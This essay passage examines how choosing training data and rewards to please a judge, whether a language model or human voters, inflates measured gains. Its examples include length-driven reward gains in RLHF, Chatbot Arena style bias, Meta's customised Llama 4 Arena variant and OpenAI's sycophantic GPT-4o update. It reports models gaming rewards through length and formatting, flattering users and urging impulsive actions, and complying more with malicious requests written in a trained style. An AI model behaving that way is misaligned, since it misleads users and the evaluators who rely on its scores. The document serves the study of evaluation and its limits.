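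They go too far in saying that warmth isn't to blame, though. Most of the damage disappeared when they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, but warm replies still lowered all three models' MASK scores, by 23, 9 and 13 points. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. With a tone suited to each task, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. Model size may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. The cold-tone control used models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which may tolerate fine-tuning better than the small ones Shi and colleagues appear to have used.

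Other recent results also suggest that more than one style of data can cause this damage. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, made models less truthful and worsened their scores on a test for harmful attitudes. A Reddit dataset of the same size had similar effects. In one setting tested in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard fine-tuning cut Qwen3-4B's TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points. Adjusting the learning rate according to the loss reduced the drop to 2.6 points, with almost the same accuracy on the new task, so some of the harm comes from how developers train rather than from which examples they choose.

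Style can affect safety more directly. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instructions in a particular style made it more likely to comply with malicious requests written in that style. A safety test that uses only plainly worded requests could miss this.

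## What happens when data are chosen to please the evaluator

In research on instruction tuning, language models often score the training examples, rewrite the answers and judge the resulting models. DEITA, for example, used ChatGPT to score examples and GPT-4 to judge models. Large developers also use models to filter data. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Meta removed more than half of its fine-tuning data because Llama models, used as judges, had tagged it as easy.

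Suppose the models that score, rewrite and judge answers all favor headings and bullet points. The scorer keeps answers that have them, the rewriter adds more, and the trained model learns to write that way. The judge then gives the trained model a high score, which researchers count as progress even if the trained model's answers are no more accurate or useful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

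### A toy model

Suppose each example in a pool has a quality $q$ and a taste value $t$, which is how much its style appeals to the scorer for reasons unrelated to quality. The score is $s = q + t$, where $q$ and $t$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Researchers keep the top 10% by score. The top tenth of a standard normal distribution averages 1.755, and the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the selected examples average 1.755 × 1.414, or 2.48. Quality and taste vary equally, so each contributes half, and average quality rises by only 1.24. Selecting on quality itself would have raised it by 1.755.

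If the judge has the same taste as the scorer, the measured improvement is the full 2.48, twice the real improvement. If their tastes are unrelated, it is 1.24 on average, and if their tastes have a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.86.

If quality keeps a standard deviation of 1 and taste has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the rise in quality is

$$\Delta q = \frac{1.755}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}$$

| Standard deviation of taste | Real rise in quality | Rise reported by a judge with the same taste |
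|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 3.92 |

As taste varies more, the real improvement shrinks and the reported one grows.

The model is too favorable to selection because it assumes that quality and taste are independent, which means that selecting by score always raises quality. If an appealing style tends to come at the expense of quality, selection can lower quality. For example, with a standard deviation of 2 for taste and a correlation of −0.6 between taste and quality, keeping the top tenth raises the score by 2.83 and lowers quality by 0.22.

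This model also describes only the training examples, not the language model that learns from them. A language model doesn't improve in fixed proportion to the quality of its examples, and a high-scoring subset may cover fewer kinds of request. The model leaves out rewriting, which can give answers more of the favored style than any in the original pool. Finally, it assigns no value to taste, which is unfair to readers who want clear formatting.

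### Training on a judge's favorite answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran most of this loop as an experiment in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. GPT-4o scored answers to 142 questions, and they kept the 50 questions with the highest-scoring answers. GPT-4o then wrote biased versions of those answers, with, for example, padding, an emotional tone or irrelevant references, and revised each one until it scored at least 9 out of 10.

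Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, on either the clean or the biased answers. The tuned models then answered the other 92 questions. Two judges scored these new answers from 1 to 10: GPT-4o, which had picked the training answers, and JudgeLM, a small open model trained for judging.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o's score | JudgeLM's score |
|---|---|---|
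| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean answers | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 10 biased answers | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,050 Alpaca examples | 8.73 | 7.78 |

Training on ten answers raised the model's score from GPT-4o by 0.79, and training on 50 did practically no better. Ten answers can't teach a model many facts, so it probably learned a way of answering that GPT-4o rates highly. The same model's score rose by only 0.23 when the judge was JudgeLM, which had no part in choosing the data. This difference could arise because the model learned GPT-4o's preferences, or because the two judges differ in their ability to recognize good answers.

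The gain looks less special next to the Alpaca row. Examples that no judge had selected raised the score from GPT-4o by 85% as much, though there were a hundred times as many of them. When Gao and colleagues added the 50 clean answers to 1,000 Alpaca examples, the score was 8.74, compared with 8.73 for Alpaca alone. JudgeLM scored the Alpaca model below the original, so the two judges' scores conflict on whether that training helped.

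GPT-4o preferred the models trained on clean data, while JudgeLM preferred the ones trained on biased data at all three sizes. The paper's abstract says that biased data can significantly degrade performance, but the models trained on it still beat the original model under both judges.

Better evidence for clean data comes from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On both tests, both judges gave higher marks to the model trained on 50 clean answers. With GPT-4o and a short prompt, it scored 5.64 to 5.22 on GPQA. Both tests have answer keys, but Gao and colleagues report only the judges' marks. The study shows that training on a few well-liked answers can raise a judge's score, but not how much of the rise came from better answers.

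### Length as a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback optimizes more strongly for an evaluator's preferences than data selection does. Selection chooses from a fixed pool, usually once. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

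In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose short answers earn a reward of 1 and long ones 2, both before and after training, while the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%. The average reward then rises from 1.2 to 1.8 entirely because more of the answers are long.

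They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has people's ratings of long answers, Stack uses votes on technical questions, and RLCD has pairs of answers that a model generated when prompted for a better one and a worse one.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
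| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward at a set target length, and it did about as well. Both here and in choosing the longest training answers, a word count nearly matched or beat a measure of quality that takes much more work to produce.

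The win rates come from OpenAI models imitating human judges, so verbosity bias could explain some of them, but it can't easily explain all of them. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers averaging 141 tokens, with a win rate of 48%. Training for length produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but a higher win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it toward more description.

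### When people are the evaluators

Developers can also optimize for human taste. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose between two anonymous answers, and their votes determine each model's score. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) adjusted the scores for style by adding answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the statistical model behind them. It measures length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and for 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

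With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, added controls for emoji and tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses rely on observed votes alone, so long or cheerful answers may have won partly because they were better.

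The Llama 4 release in April 2025 suggested that a developer had acted on such preferences. Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for its Maverick model and attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, and the public version ranked 32nd a week later. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

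In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the benchmark site did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta also denied training on test sets. But in The Decoder's January 2026 article *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, says the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

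Controlling for length and formatting lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so those features don't seem to explain most of its lead over the public version. Tone may explain more, since that version also dropped when Arena controlled for sentiment and emoji. The two versions may also have differed in substance.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Some of them work at Cohere, which submits competing models, as the paper discloses. The researchers argue that a company can gain points by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this difference is within the margin of error. That is true,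 but picking the higher of two noisy scores still inflates the result. With a margin of error of about 21 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to label the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Willison complained that the platform's first reply had not addressed the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but a variant whose tone appealed to the first voters will probably appeal to the next ones too. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained.

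In another experiment, closer to data selection, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Chatbot Arena. As that share increased, the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its MMLU scores changed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses a language-model judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. The MMLU scores don't prove that the gain was superficial, because training on people's real requests could make a model more useful without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions.

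The most serious case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had become sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

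Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the user data were positive. The user trial also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the signal that had helped train it. This is the selection loop with people in place of a language-model judge, although OpenAI adjusted a reward rather than choosing examples from a pool.

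### When taste is legitimate

Some stylistic preferences are reasonable, since readers value answers that are easy to follow and extra detail often helps them. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers can be more informative. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the model people like best.

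Suppose that in the toy model, half the variance in taste comes from things readers value, such as clear organization, and the other half from an irrelevant quirk. Selecting the top tenth then raises the combined value of quality and legitimate style by 1.86. The judge's score still rises by 2.48, so three quarters of the measured gain is real.

The size of the legitimate part depends on the user and the task. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) acknowledges that a single default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It also says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Timing matters because a person may enjoy an answer that confirms a bad plan and regret it after acting on it. A preference is a poor guide to quality if the reader would drop it on learning the facts, or if it persists even after the reader learns that the answer was wrong.

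### Remedies

A simple first step is to use a judge unrelated to the model that scored or wrote the data. In the toy model, this lowers the reported gain from 2.48 to the true 1.24, but it doesn't improve the training data. To do that, researchers could select data by the average score of several models. Four scorers with independent tastes would raise quality by 1.57 instead of 1.24. If their tastes had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the gain would be 1.38, and adding more such scorers could not raise it above 1.43. Models trained on similar text may well have correlated tastes, even if different companies built them.

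Researchers who have to use a related judge can try to correct its bias. Li, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 on comparisons that people had already labeled, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT text. GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Changing the judge's prompt did not help (the gap was 18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3. They also found that the smallest trained models benefited most from a related judge, which is worrying because most selection experiments use small models.

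Length and style controls adjust only for the features that someone thought to measure. Arena's first version of style control ignored tone, which turned out to matter. Such controls can also overcorrect, as length-controlled win rates can. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT preferences so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either the model had learned mostly length, or the balancing discarded too much data for it to learn anything else.

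Ground-truth tests are the best check on accuracy, but the format of an answer can still affect the score. The Decoder reports that the smaller Llama 4 model's overall index rose from 36 to 43 when the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

Human raters can judge the open-ended answers that such tests leave out. They don't share a language model's quirks, but they have biases of their own, as the Chatbot Arena votes show. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* found that crowd workers, experts and language models were all biased when rating deliberately flawed answers. The GPT-4o case suggests that a few experts who use a model at length can notice problems that thousands of quick ratings miss. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when user tests look good.

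Comparing against a random baseline does not correct for a biased judge. In the toy model, the judge's scores would still show a gain of 2.48 over random examples. Researchers therefore need to compare the selected and random subsets using a measure they did not use for selection. If they also rewrite the selected answers, they should rewrite the random ones in the same way, so that a gain from rewriting is not mistaken for a gain from selection.
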